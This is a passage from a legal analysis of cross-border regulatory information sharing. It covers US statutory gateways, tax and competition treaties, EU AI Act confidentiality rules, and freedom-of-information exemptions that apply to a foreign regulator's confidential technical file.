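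For drugs, section 708 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers both permission to send information and protection for what is received. To send trade secrets abroad under section 708(c), the FDA needs a written agreement with a foreign government that the FDA has certified as having the "authority and demonstrated ability" to protect them. Only the FDA's Commissioner may make this decision. The agreement must commit the foreign government to secrecy until the drug's sponsor permits disclosure or the US health secretary declares a relevant public health emergency.

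The phrase "demonstrated ability" makes this test stricter than IOSCO's admission review, which mainly covers legal powers. An agency with excellent secrecy laws but a record of leaks should fail the test. In practice, the FDA certifies individual agencies, including Malta's veterinary and phytosanitary authority and, as the FDA explains in their confidentiality commitment, the UK's medicines regulator.

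The statute limits what the FDA may send even to a certified agency. The FDA can share trade secrets from a factory inspection if the foreign government could otherwise obtain them and will use them only for civil regulation. It can share other trade secrets for an investigation if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a drug could cause serious harm or death.

The SEC's gateway is much more flexible. Under section 24(c) of the Securities Exchange Act, it may give any information it holds to foreign recipients it considers appropriate under its rules. Recipients must show they need the information and give whatever assurances of confidentiality the SEC thinks suitable.

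The SAFE WEB Act of 2006 gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, its gateway. To receive material, a foreign law enforcement agency must promise confidentiality in writing, restrict its use of the material to law enforcement and explain its legal basis for keeping the material secret. It can do this in a memorandum. The Act is temporary, and in 2020 Congress extended it to September 2027. Regulators who rely on a temporary gateway for an exchange have to consider what happens if it expires.

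All three statutes also protect information that comes in, but on different conditions.

| | FDA: section 708(b) | SEC: section 24(d) | FTC: SAFE WEB Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material covered | Drug information about inspections, investigations or serious risks to health | Records from a foreign securities authority | Material from a foreign government agency |
| What the foreign authority must do | Supply it voluntarily on condition that it stays secret | State that publication would break its own law | Request confidentiality, or otherwise rule out disclosure, as a condition of supplying it |
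| Agreement or procedure | Written agreement required | Memorandum or SEC-authorised procedure | No separate agreement required |
| Time limit | As agreed, or 36 months if the agreement gives no date | None | None |
| Who can still obtain it | Congress, or anyone with a US court order | Congress, or a US court in a case brought by the government or the SEC | Congress, or a US court in a case brought by the government or the FTC |

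A foreign drug regulator could overlook the time limit in section 708. If the agreement gives no date, the section's protection lasts no more than three years, while a manufacturing process can remain valuable for decades. Other legal protections may still apply after the three years, but the regulator should make sure that the agreement specifies a period long enough for the secrets it plans to send.

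### How one country's statute activates another's

Section 24(d) protects records that the SEC receives from a foreign authority only if that authority has "in good faith determined and represented" that public disclosure would violate the laws that apply to it. The SEC must also have obtained the records under a memorandum or a procedure that it has authorised. If both conditions are met, nobody can compel the SEC to disclose the records, except in the cases listed in the table.

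Suppose the FCA sends the SEC a confidential file about a UK broker. Section 348 forbids the FCA to publish the file without consent, so the FCA can truthfully tell the SEC that publication would break UK law. That statement brings the file within section 24(d). The US protection therefore depends on the UK ban, even though the ban does not itself apply in the United States.

Under this arrangement, the SEC does not need to be an expert in every foreign secrecy law. The statute requires a good-faith determination by the foreign authority, so a US court would probably not need to decide whether that authority had interpreted its own law correctly.

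But an authority without a suitable secrecy law cannot make the required statement. A promise of confidentiality to the firm, or a policy against publication, is not obviously a law that disclosure would violate. The FTC's protection is easier to obtain, because the foreign agency only has to make confidentiality a condition of supplying the material. The FTC's rule is therefore the more useful model for authorities that hold information by agreement.

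### The demanding antitrust gateway

The SAFE WEB Act's gateway excludes antitrust material, which is covered by the International Antitrust Enforcement Assistance Act of 1994. The 1994 Act lets the Justice Department and the FTC share confidential evidence with foreign competition authorities and gather evidence for them, but only under a special mutual assistance agreement.

Under the Act, the foreign authority must offer comparable help in return and protect the evidence at least as well as US law does. The agreement must describe the relevant foreign confidentiality laws, including the penalties for breaking them. US officials must publish a proposed agreement and invite comments before signing it. They must also decide that each request is consistent with the US public interest. The Act excludes the filings that companies make before a merger, which are among the documents competition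 authorities most often want to compare.

The United States signed an agreement under the Act with Australia in 1999. In 2007 the Antitrust Modernization Commission, which Congress had set up to review US antitrust law, reported that this was still the only one. The commission said one obstacle was that the Act appeared to require agreements to allow some use of the evidence outside antitrust enforcement. It recommended that Congress clarify that agreements did not have to allow such use.

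Competition authorities can rely on a company's consent instead of a statutory gateway when the company benefits from the exchange. Companies planning a merger often waive confidentiality so that several authorities can discuss the case, because inconsistent decisions would cause them delay and expense. Consent works less well in cartel cases, where a suspect has little reason to help another authority build a case against it.

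A gateway with strict conditions can still be used. The FDA has certified several foreign agencies under the drug statute, which is also strict. The antitrust Act, which has produced few agreements, requires more of the foreign country, including reciprocal help that may need new legislation. A government that models its gateway on the antitrust Act may protect information very well but exchange very little of it.

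### Equivalence and adequacy in the EU

In EU banking law, Article 55 of the Capital Requirements Directive allows member states to make information-sharing agreements with supervisors outside the EU only if the information is guaranteed professional secrecy at least equivalent to the EU's own. The recipient must also need the information for supervision. If it came from another member state, that state's authority must expressly agree to the disclosure.

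Since 2015 the European Banking Authority has published assessments of foreign supervisors' confidentiality rules, which saves each national supervisor from repeating the research. Like IOSCO's admission review, the assessments mainly cover the law.

The EU AI Act sets a looser test. Article 78, which has applied since August 2025, requires the European Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data they strictly need, must have adequate cybersecurity, and must delete the data when they no longer need it.

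Article 78(5) allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with foreign "regulatory authorities" where necessary, in line with relevant international and trade agreements. They must first have a bilateral or multilateral confidentiality arrangement with those authorities that guarantees "an adequate level of confidentiality". The paragraph does not require them to notify the firm the information came from or get its consent.

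The Act does not define "adequate" here, but the word presumably means something less than the equivalence that banking law requires. An "arrangement" could include a non-binding memorandum, though it is hard to see how a memorandum alone could guarantee confidentiality. The safer reading is that the recipient's national law must back the guarantee. It is unclear whether a government body that tests AI models but regulates nobody counts as a "regulatory authority". If it does not, Article 78(5) gives the Commission no basis for sending it a company's confidential information.

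### Why A's statute stops at the border

All these gateways control what the sending regulator may disclose, but they have much less control over what happens to the information afterwards. On its face, section 348 applies to anyone who obtains information from the FCA, including an official at a foreign regulator. But UK courts generally presume that Parliament does not intend to regulate what foreigners do abroad. Even if a court held that section 348 applied, UK prosecutors would still have to bring the official to the UK, and the official might claim immunity as a representative of a foreign state.

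There are exceptions. A former FCA employee who moves abroad is still subject to the ban, and UK authorities could prosecute if they returned. B's official might also visit A's country or work there on secondment. These cases are too unusual for the ban to protect an ordinary exchange of files.

Conditions on use have the same weakness. When the Bank of England sends a foreign authority information about a failing bank, the regulations require the recipient to use it only for the purpose for which it was sent. The Bank can examine the recipient's law beforehand and refuse to send the information, but once it has sent it, the Bank cannot order the foreign authority to comply.

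For this reason, the stricter gateways make A's permission to send anything depend on B's law. If B's official then leaks the technical file, A's statute may justify ending the exchange, but any punishment will almost certainly have to come under B's law.

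## Treaty clauses: what binds the state and what national law must add

A treaty clause binds the receiving authority's state, but the official who handles the file and the judge who rules on a request to see it work under national law. In many countries, they cannot apply the clause until the legislature passes a law implementing it.

### When a treaty counts as law inside the country

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), states must perform their treaties in good faith, and a state cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking one. Suppose a treaty forbids authority B to release a file, but B's freedom-of-information law requires it to. If B releases the file, its state breaches the treaty. A state is also responsible under international law for what its agencies and courts do, even if they are independent of the government that signed.

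Constitutions differ on whether a treaty also counts as domestic law. UK courts do not enforce a treaty unless Parliament has given it effect in a statute. The Dutch constitution lets courts apply some treaty provisions directly, in place of a conflicting statute if there is one. The US constitution makes treaties part of the law of the land, but in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that some treaty obligations have no force in US courts until Congress legislates.

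A treaty provision has direct effect if national courts can apply it without a statute. The constitution must allow this, and the provision must be precise enough. For agreements concluded by the EU, the EU's Court of Justice asks whether the provision contains a clear and precise obligation that does not depend on any further measure. A ban on disclosing a file to anyone outside a fixed list could pass that test, but a promise to take "appropriate measures" probably could not, because someone still has to decide what the measures are.

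Confidentiality clauses seldom set penalties, even when they have direct effect, and a court is unlikely to punish an official for breaking a treaty unless a criminal statute supports the charge. States therefore often pass implementing legislation that turns the state's treaty obligation into duties for particular people.

### The tax clause, part by part

Tax authorities have the most developed treaty clauses. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, publishes a Model Tax Convention for states negotiating bilateral treaties. The model's wording binds two states only when they put it into a treaty. The United Nations' *Revised Article 26 (Exchange of Information) and Revised (2008) Commentary* (2008), written for treaties between developed and developing countries, has almost the same secrecy clause as Article 26(2) of the OECD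 model.

Article 22 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters* (1988) serves the same purpose in a multilateral treaty. The convention, unlike the model, binds the states that ratify it. Since a 2010 protocol came into force, countries outside the OECD and the Council of Europe have been able to ask to join.

Both clauses begin by requiring equal treatment, so the receiving state must keep the information secret "in the same manner as information obtained under" its domestic law. This sets no fixed level of protection. Finland and Norway, for example, publish some of their residents' tax data, so equal treatment alone might not protect much there.

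Article 22 sets a minimum level of confidentiality by limiting who may receive the information. The receiving state may "in any case" disclose it only to people and authorities concerned with assessing or collecting taxes, enforcing them, prosecuting offences, deciding appeals or overseeing this work. This excludes journalists, competitors and unrelated government departments. The OECD's *Commentary on Article 26 Concerning the Exchange of Information* describes the addition of overseers to the model in 2005 as a reversal of the previous rule.

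These recipients may use the information only for tax purposes, but they may reveal it in public court proceedings and in judgments. A secret can therefore become public through a tax case without any breach of the treaty.

Other uses need the consent of the supplying state's tax authority. Since 2012 the OECD model has also required the laws of both states to allow the new use, while the multilateral convention requires only the supplying state's law to allow it. The supplying state's authority must also approve before the recipient passes the information to a third country that has joined the convention. Neither clause gives the taxpayer a role in the decision. However, a state that joins the convention can declare that its authorities may inform its own residents or nationals before sending information about them.

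The convention allows a state to refuse to supply information that would disclose a trade secret or trade process, but does not forbid the state from sending it. The UN model has the same exception. Because of this exception, tax authorities' long experience with these clauses comes mainly from financial records, and less from the kind of manufacturing secret in the technical file.

### What the OECD says about freedom-of-information laws

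The OECD's commentary on how to read the model is influential but is not part of any treaty. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* to the multilateral convention also states that its interpretation is not binding, but adds that provisions which follow the 2008 OECD model should generally have the meaning given in the OECD commentary.

Under the commentary, tax authorities should not disclose exchanged information to anyone not on the list of permitted recipients, "regardless of domestic information disclosure laws such as freedom of information". The *Update to the Commentary on Article 26* (2024), which the OECD Council approved in February, kept this rule but added an exception. A state may now disclose statistics, notes and summaries based on exchanged information if they do not directly or indirectly reveal any taxpayer's identity. The sending and receiving states must first consult,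 conclude that disclosure would not impair tax administration in either country, and keep a written record.

According to the OECD's *Guidance on the application of the confidentiality provisions of the Convention* (2021), the exception arose because tax authorities wanted to know whether they could give aggregate figures to other countries, to the teams that review their performance, or to the public. The guidance confirmed that secrecy covers both the document received from abroad and any summary or memorandum that incorporates its information, so an official cannot avoid the clause by paraphrasing a file.

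The 2024 update also narrowed taxpayers' access to exchanged information to what bears on the outcome of their own tax matter. The reason, according to the 2021 guidance, is that a taxpayer is not a party to the treaty, so the treaty's use restriction does not apply to them and they can pass the information to anyone unless national law stops them. For example, a multinational's local subsidiary generally cannot see the group's country-by-country report that the local tax authority received from abroad, because the authority may not base a tax assessment on that report.

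The update is more generous to the receiving authority, which may use information about one taxpayer in a case against another without telling the sender. The OECD included the revised commentary in its 2025 update of the model, according to EY (2025).

The rule on freedom-of-information laws is less secure than it sounds because, according to the same commentary, keeping the secret is "a matter of domestic laws" and any penalties come from the receiving state's own law. If that state's freedom-of-information statute has no exemption for treaty information and its courts do not give treaties direct effect, an official answering a request will probably have to follow the statute and release the information, even though the treaty forbids it and the sending state can suspend its assistance.

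### How the United States put the tax clause into its code

Congress dealt with this problem in section 6105 of the US tax code, *Confidentiality of information arising under treaty obligations*. Its main rule reads, "Tax convention information shall not be disclosed." That term covers agreements between tax authorities under a treaty, applications for relief, the related background documents, and any other exchanged information that the treaty treats as confidential or secret.

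Because of that last category, a record that is secret under the treaty is also secret under US law, so Congress did not have to list every kind of protected record. Under the securities statute, by contrast, US protection depends on what the foreign regulator says about its own country's law.

There are four exceptions:

1. Officials may disclose the information to people and authorities who are entitled to it under the treaty, which brings the closed list into US law.
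2. The ban does not apply to general procedural rules on how to apply for relief under a treaty.
3. Officials may disclose the information on the same terms as domestic tax information under certain provisions on terrorism. If a foreign government supplied it, they need that government's written consent.
4. The Treasury Secretary may release information that does not relate to a particular taxpayer, after consulting the other parties to the treaty and determining that release would not impair tax administration.

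The fourth exception closely resembles the one the OECD added to its commentary in 2024. The third gives a foreign government's refusal legal force inside the United States, even where the information might concern terrorism. A memorandum could contain the same promise, but officials could not rely on it if another statute required them to hand over the information.

Section 6105 determines what the agency may disclose but contains no penalties, so an official who leaks can be punished only under other US law.

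### Two competition treaties

Outside tax, the EU's 2013 agreement with Switzerland shows how a treaty can permit an exchange as well as protect it. The EU already had competition agreements with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Korea, but under these the authorities could not exchange evidence from their investigations unless the company that supplied it agreed. The Swiss agreement was the first to remove that condition, as Vincent Martenet, then president of the Swiss competition authority, explained in a talk. Martenet (2017), in *Switzerland's Competition Law Relationship with the EU*, set out the terms:

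- The two authorities may discuss any information they need for their cooperation.
- Without the company's consent, they may send each other only information from their formal investigations. The recipient must ask in writing and must be investigating the same or related conduct.
- They may not discuss or send what a company revealed in return for leniency or a settlement, unless it consents.
- The recipient may use the information only to enforce its competition law, for the purpose stated in the request, and not to penalise individuals.

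The receiving authority must keep the information confidential according to its own legislation and "oppose" any third party's application for it. This duty is firmer than the one in the IOSCO memorandum, under which a regulator asserts whatever exemptions are appropriate. But the agreement still allows disclosure under laws on public access to documents. A draft in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion of an Agreement* (2012) allowed only disclosure indispensable for exercising the right of access, and required the recipient to keep business secrets fully protected even then. Under that wording, the technical file's process description would be better protected than its test results, unless the results also counted as business secrets.

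When the Swiss parliament approved the agreement in June 2014, it added Article 42b to the *Cartel Act* (1995). This article allows the Swiss authority to send confidential data abroad without the company's consent only under an international agreement. Some of the article's conditions are stricter than the agreement's. For instance, the conduct must also be unlawful under Swiss law, and the foreign procedure must safeguard official secrecy. The authority can apply these extra conditions without breaching the agreement, because the agreement never obliges it to send anything.

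Article 42b also requires the authority to notify the company and invite its views before sending the data, which neither the tax clauses nor IOSCO's memorandum requires. According to Martenet, the company cannot appeal against the decision.

By July 2017, more than two years after the agreement came into force, the two authorities had not sent each other any information under it, even though the exchange of evidence was its main innovation. They had often discussed mergers that both were reviewing, and no longer needed the companies' permission to do so. Most of the early benefit came from these discussions.

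The UK and the EU signed a more cautious agreement in February 2026. It was not yet in force when the government presented it to Parliament in April (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Cooperation on the Application of their Respective Competition Laws*, 2026). Under Article 12, nothing in the agreement requires a change to existing domestic law or prevents an authority from doing what that law requires. The agreement is not itself a gateway, because the authorities may share information only if their own law already allows it.

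The law firm A&L Goodbody's *EU-UK Competition Cooperation Agreement is Signed* points to an apparent mismatch between the agreement and the European Commission's press release. The agreement does not require companies' consent where domestic law allows sharing without it, but the press release states that consent "will remain necessary". The Commission was probably describing what its own law currently allows.

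The agreement allows a receiving authority to disclose information when its own law requires it, but the authority must tell the sender promptly and disclose no more than it has to. This is close to IOSCO's exception for legally enforceable demands, except that here the duty to warn the sender is binding. The limits on onward disclosure are tougher. A recipient needs written approval to pass information to a competition authority in a third country, and may never pass it to any other kind of authority there.

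### Medicine inspections: a treaty, a statute and a promise

Under the 1998 *Agreement on mutual recognition between the European Community and the United States*, the two sides accept each other's product testing and inspections. Article 17 obliges each side to keep exchanged information confidential "to the extent required under its laws", which on its own adds almost nothing to those laws. The article's second paragraph is much stronger and bars either side from disclosing trade secrets or confidential commercial information to the public. But it begins with "In particular", so a government could argue that the qualification in the first paragraph also applies to the second.

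The EU and the US never fully implemented the 1998 treaty's annex on medicine factories. One of the main obstacles, according to PharmTech's *EU-US Mutual Recognition Agreement GMP Inspections*, was disagreement over how far to protect commercial information. They replaced the annex in 2017. Under the Official Journal of the European Union's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017), an authority that the other side has recognised must send an inspection report on a marketed medicine within 30 days of a request. The new annex sets aside several articles of the 1998 treaty but leaves Article 17, the confidentiality clause, in force.

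Even so, the treaty alone did not allow the FDA to send complete reports. The FDA still relied on its statutory gateway for trade secrets, and it said it had to sign a confidentiality agreement with each EU country before it could share unredacted reports, according to *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information* (Brennan, 2017). The annex could not have replaced the gateway's check on whether a recipient can keep secrets, because none of its seven criteria for recognising an inspectorate, which include trained staff and sufficient resources, concerns confidentiality.

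The UK medicines regulator, then still part of the EU system, gave its commitment in October 2017. It promised to tell the FDA promptly of any change in UK law that affected its ability to honour the commitment. The text says it is not intended to create rights or obligations "under international or other law". So a binding treaty required the authorities to send reports, a US statute set the conditions for sending trade secrets, and the UK regulator met those conditions with a non-binding document.

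The treaties differ in more than their secrecy clauses:

| | Must an authority send information? | What may the recipient use it for? | What if its own access law requires disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral tax convention | Yes, with exceptions that include trade secrets | Tax, or another purpose that the supplying state's law allows and its authority approves | Only listed recipients may have it |
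| EU-Switzerland, competition | No | Competition enforcement in the same or a related case | Disclosure allowed, with business secrets protected |
| UK-EU, competition (signed 2026) | No | Competition enforcement, or another purpose with the sender's consent | Warn the sender and disclose as little as possible |
| EU-US, medicine inspections | Yes, inspection documents on request | No restriction in the confidentiality article | No specific rule; trade secrets must not become public |

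### General security agreements

States also make treaties, often called general security agreements, to protect each other's classified information. The EU and the UK, for example, concluded one in December 2020 alongside their trade agreement. These treaties typically include a table matching the two sides' classification levels, so that a document that one side marks "secret" gets the corresponding protection from the other. The recipient gives access only to people who need the information and, at the higher levels, have security clearance. It does not pass the information to a third country without the originator's consent, and it reports any loss or leak.

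Such an agreement needs less new legislation than a tax treaty might, because most states already have vetting systems, secure networks and criminal laws on official secrets. The agreement extends these to foreign documents.

It is of limited use to regulators because it covers only information that a government has classified, and a trade secret is not classified merely because it is valuable. Under the 2009 US order on classification, officials must be able to identify damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause, and they may not classify information in order to restrain competition. A study of how to disable a reactor's safety systems might well qualify, but a method of coating tablets would not, however much its owner would lose from a leak.

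Classification also makes a file harder to use. If A could classify the technical file, B's best reviewers might lack the clearance to read it, and B might have to buy secure computers before it could accept the file.

### Time, rigidity and what a state gets in return

Treaties take time to negotiate and approve. The EU and Switzerland held their first exploratory talks on a competition agreement in 2006 and 2007, began formal negotiations in March 2011 and signed in May 2013. The Swiss parliament approved the agreement in June 2014. The EU completed its own approval in October, with the European Parliament's consent, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 October 2014 on the conclusion of an Agreement* (2014). The agreement came into force that December, about eight years after the first talks.

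Joining an existing treaty is faster. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters* (2010) records that the UK signed the multilateral tax convention in May 2007 and that it came into force for the UK on 1 May 2008. But a latecomer has to accept the text largely as it stands. The tax convention lets states opt out of some obligations, such as helping to collect foreign taxes, but not out of its secrecy clause. This is inflexible, but a state sending information knows that every other member has accepted the same clause.

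Negotiators can make a treaty easier to update. The 1998 EU-US treaty set up a joint committee with power to amend the annexes, which adopted the new medicines annex in 2017. The OECD revises its commentary without reopening the many treaties based on its model, though states may disagree about whether a new commentary should change the meaning of an older treaty.

A treaty offers more continuity than a memorandum. A new government inherits its predecessor's treaties and must follow the exit procedure to leave them. The notice period can be short, at three months for the tax convention and 60 days for the UK-EU agreement. More important for a firm, both treaties continue to protect information already exchanged. A state that leaves the tax convention must observe its secrecy clause for as long as it keeps the documents. IOSCO's memorandum has a similar rule, but it is not legally binding.

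Political disputes can still threaten a treaty. In August 2019, during a dispute over trade and wartime history, South Korea announced that it would end its agreement with Japan on protecting military information. It suspended the decision in November, hours before the agreement was due to lapse.

A breach also gives the injured state a legal claim, but the claim may be hard to bring before a court. The UK-EU competition agreement excludes the dispute procedure in the wider trade agreement, and the tax convention requires the authorities to try to settle their differences by mutual agreement. In these cases the claim mainly strengthens a diplomatic complaint.

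The effect in national courts may matter more. Where a clause has direct effect, B can ask a judge to apply it. Even in the UK, courts try to interpret an ambiguous statute to comply with the country's treaties. A treaty that needs parliamentary approval also puts the question of secrecy to the legislators who can change the law, as happened in Switzerland. But a legislature can protect foreign files without a treaty, as the US Congress did for the SEC and the FTC. A government that mainly wants to protect incoming files could therefore pass a statute first and decide later whether it needs a treaty.

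### The technical file under a treaty

Suppose A sends the technical file under a treaty with a closed list like the one in the tax convention, and B's legislature has passed a statute like section 6105. The journalist is not on the list, so B's own law requires it to refuse. The litigant who wants the test results for an injury claim is not on the list either, and B can cite the statute in court.

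Without the statute, B's state has the same duty to A's state, but B may have no basis in national law for withholding the file. If B then releases it because freedom-of-information law requires it to, B acts lawfully under national law, but its state breaches the treaty. Under a clause like the one in the UK-EU agreement, the release would not be a breach, provided that B warned A and released only what the law required.

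B's state will normally be responsible to A's state if B's official leaks the process description while acting in an official capacity. Responsibility is harder to establish if the official sells the secret purely for private gain, although B's state may still have failed in its own duty to protect the file. In either case, any punishment of the official depends on B's criminal and employment law. The originating firm could rely on the treaty clause only if B's courts gave it direct effect and read it as protecting firms as well as states.

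## Freedom-of-information requests: which device protects the file

Authority B can refuse the journalist's request for the technical file only if an exemption in its own freedom-of-information law applies. Some exemptions are absolute, so B can rely on them without weighing the public interest. Others come with a public-interest test, and B must release the information unless the reasons for secrecy outweigh the reasons for release. A statute that forbids disclosure usually protects the file best. A memorandum can also help, because several exemptions depend on whether A supplied the file in confidence.

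### The UK: what the foreign state expects

Four exemptions in the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 could apply to the file:

| Section | What it covers | Absolute? |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Confidential information from a foreign state, and information whose release would be likely to harm the UK's foreign relations or interests abroad | No |
| 41 | Information from someone else, if its release would be a breach of confidence that a court would act on | Yes |
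| 43 | Trade secrets, and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests | No |
| 44 | Information that legislation forbids the authority to disclose | Yes |

Under section 27, information from another state is confidential while the terms on which the UK obtained it "require it to be held in confidence", or while the circumstances make it reasonable for that state to expect secrecy. A "state" includes any organ of its government, so a foreign regulator should normally qualify. B does not have to show that release would cause harm.

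This rule can give legal effect to a non-binding memorandum. A cannot sue B for breaking the memorandum, but B can cite it as evidence of the terms on which A sent the file. Even if a requester argued that a non-binding text cannot "require" anything, the memorandum would help show that A's expectation of secrecy was reasonable.

B still has to apply the public-interest test. Damage to relations with A's country weighs against release, and the threshold is fairly low. In a 2008 case about memoranda on arms sales to Saudi Arabia, the Information Tribunal held that disclosure harms relations if it makes them more difficult or calls for a diplomatic response to limit the damage. But if the test results revealed a danger to patients, the public interest in publishing them could outweigh A's expectation of confidentiality.

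Section 41 is an absolute exemption, but applying it involves a similar balancing exercise. B can use it only if A or the originating firm could win a claim for breach of confidence, and English courts do not enforce a confidence when the public interest in disclosure outweighs it. Unlike section 27, which requires B to justify secrecy, section 41 requires good enough reasons to override the confidence. The firm may have a claim even if it never dealt with B, because anyone who receives information knowing that it is confidential can owe a duty to protect it.

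The section 43 exemption depends on what is in the file, whoever sent it. The process description is exempt as a trade secret, even without evidence of harm. For the test results, B must show that publication would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests. Both exemptions are subject to the public-interest test.

Section 44 gives the strongest protection. The FCA has used it to refuse a request for information covered by section 348, which bans disclosure by financial regulators. The FCA told the requester that releasing the information would be a crime and that it did not need to weigh the public interest.

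A treaty clause has this effect only if Parliament has put it into a statute. Otherwise B has to rely on section 27 or the other exemptions. Tax records are safer because a 2005 statute forbids the UK tax authority to disclose information about identifiable taxpayers and expressly makes that information exempt under section 44. The authority therefore does not need to rely on the treaty.

Even statutory bans on disclosure do not apply to requests for environmental information, which come under separate regulations from 2004 that override such bans. A nuclear regulator asked about a foreign reactor's radioactive discharges could still cite international relations as a reason to refuse, but it would have to apply a public-interest test. It could not rely on commercial confidentiality to withhold information about emissions.

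### How far a statutory ban reaches

In a 2009 case, the High Court considered whether a ban on disclosing what a regulator has received also covers lists, summaries and other documents that the regulator writes itself. The case concerned two requests to the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor. Allen & Overy's *Financial Services Authority v Information Commissioner* describes the judgment.

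One requester, Mr Owen, wanted to know how many firms, and which ones, had used "inappropriate charges" to set premiums for mortgage endowments. The other, Mr Lewis, asked about firms that advised on equity release, a way of borrowing against a home. He wanted the names of all those that the FSA's mystery shoppers had visited and of seven that the FSA had investigated further.

The Information Tribunal had ordered disclosure after considering only the words the FSA would release, and a list of names reveals little by itself. Mr Justice Munby rejected this approach because the meaning of an answer depends on the question. Naming firms in reply to Owen would have revealed which firms used inappropriate charges, and the FSA knew this only because the firms had told it.

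The judge split Lewis's request. The FSA had chosen which firms to visit, so the full list was its own information and fell outside the ban. But the ban covered the seven names. The FSA had already announced that advisers at all seven firms had failed to explain an important point to customers, so publishing the names would have shown which firms it had criticised.

B could therefore refuse to name the firms whose products failed a test if it learned of the failures from technical files it had received. The ban may not cover B's own choices, such as which products to investigate. It is also harder to apply to results from B's own laboratory, although those results might reveal something from the files.

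### The United States: a promise is not a statute

Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the agency must justify each refusal, and a judge reviews the refusal afresh. The agency must also release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Since 2016 it has been able to withhold information only if it foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. Three exemptions are most relevant to a foreign file.

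Exemption 3 applies to information that another federal statute protects. The statute must leave the agency no discretion to release the information, set particular criteria for withholding it, or identify the types of information to withhold. If Congress passed it after October 2009, it must also cite the relevant paragraph of FOIA. Memoranda and agency regulations do not qualify because they are not statutes. In 1987, the federal appeals court in Washington held that even the criminal statute against leaking trade secrets does not qualify.

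A memorandum can still matter if a statute refers to it, as section 24(d) of the Securities Exchange Act does for foreign records sent to the SEC. That section counts as an Exemption 3 statute.

A treaty clause is not an Act of Congress either, but section 6105 of the tax code gives tax treaty material statutory protection. *Pacific Fisheries v. United States* concerned tax authority records connected with a Russian request for information under the two countries' tax treaty. A district court accepted that section 6105 allowed the tax authority to withhold treaty material under Exemption 3. In 2008, the Ninth Circuit sent the case back because the tax authority had not adequately shown that it had released everything it could separate from the protected material. An agency with a strong statute therefore still has to review the file and explain what it withholds.

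Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that is "privileged or confidential" and comes from a person outside the federal government. Courts have treated foreign government bodies as "persons" for this purpose, so the exemption can apply even if the firm never sent the file to B.

The Supreme Court made Exemption 4 easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received through the federal food-stamp programme. Under the test that lower courts had used since 1974, the department had to show that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test. It held that information is confidential at least where two conditions are met:

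- Its owner customarily and actually keeps it private.
- The government received it under an assurance of privacy.

The Court did not decide whether the second condition is always necessary. A memorandum should satisfy it anyway, because B has assured A in writing that it will keep the file secret. That promise can therefore be good evidence under Exemption 4, even though it is useless under Exemption 3. District courts have disagreed about how much the 2016 harm requirement adds to the *Argus Leader* test, so B would be wise to explain what competitors could do with the test results.

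B may also have to notify A before releasing commercial information. A 1987 executive order requires agencies to notify whoever submitted the information, and it expressly counts foreign governments as submitters. This works much like the notice duty in IOSCO's memorandum. But if A sent the file, the notice goes to A, and the firm the information came from may not find out unless A tells it.

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. Under the 2009 order on classification, officials presume that unauthorised disclosure of foreign government information damages national security. Foreign government information includes anything a foreign government supplies and expects the United States to keep confidential. A file from abroad is therefore easier to classify than the same file from a US firm, although officials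 would still be unlikely to classify a method of coating tablets.

### The European Union: strong on diplomacy, weaker on test results

Regulation 1049/2001 gives people in the EU a right of access to documents held by the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Other legislation extends this right to documents held by agencies such as the European Medicines Agency (EMA). National authorities follow their own countries' access laws. The regulation has two main exceptions that can apply to a foreign regulator's file.

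The first exception covers international relations. An institution must refuse access if disclosure would undermine them, without weighing the public interest in disclosure. The EU's courts also give institutions wide discretion in deciding whether disclosure would do so. In *Sison v Council* (2007), José María Sison had asked for the documents behind the Council's decision to put him on a terrorism list, and the names of the states that had supplied them. The Court of Justice upheld the Council's refusal and ruled that judges should check such decisions mainly for procedural failures, wrong facts and manifest errors.

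An institution still has to explain how disclosure could harm relations, and the risk must be reasonably foreseeable. A memorandum supports that explanation, because breaking a written promise to A could make A less willing to share information. The institution must consult A unless it is clear whether the document should be released, but the institution makes the decision. The exception is a document classified at "confidential" or above to protect essential interests, which the institution may release only with the originator's consent.

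The second exception protects commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It may not protect the test results, though the process description should be easier to defend. In 2020 two drug companies, PTC Therapeutics and MSD Animal Health, challenged EMA's decisions to release reports of their clinical and toxicology studies before the Court of Justice. The Court rejected their argument that such reports were presumed confidential as a whole, and held that a company has to explain specifically how releasing particular passages would harm it.

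The EU's Court of Justice also interprets some secrecy duties more narrowly than UK courts interpret section 348. In *Baumeister* (2018), an investor who had lost money in a fraud asked Germany's financial regulator for its file on the firm. The Court held that an EU directive imposing professional secrecy did not automatically make a supervisor's file confidential. Information is confidential only if it is not public and its release would probably harm someone's interests or the supervisory system. Business secrets more than five years old generally lose protection unless the party relying on them shows they are still commercially important. A foreign authority that sends a file to an EU financial supervisor should therefore explain why the contents are sensitive and how long they will remain so.

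### Protect Democracy v Office of the National Cyber Director

A current US case tests several of these exemptions on records about AI, although it does not involve a file from abroad. It concerns the voluntary framework under which the US government tests advanced AI models before release, and GOLD EAGLE, a programme in which agencies and companies share information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities. On 3 August 2026 an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete but declined to describe it, saying that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone".

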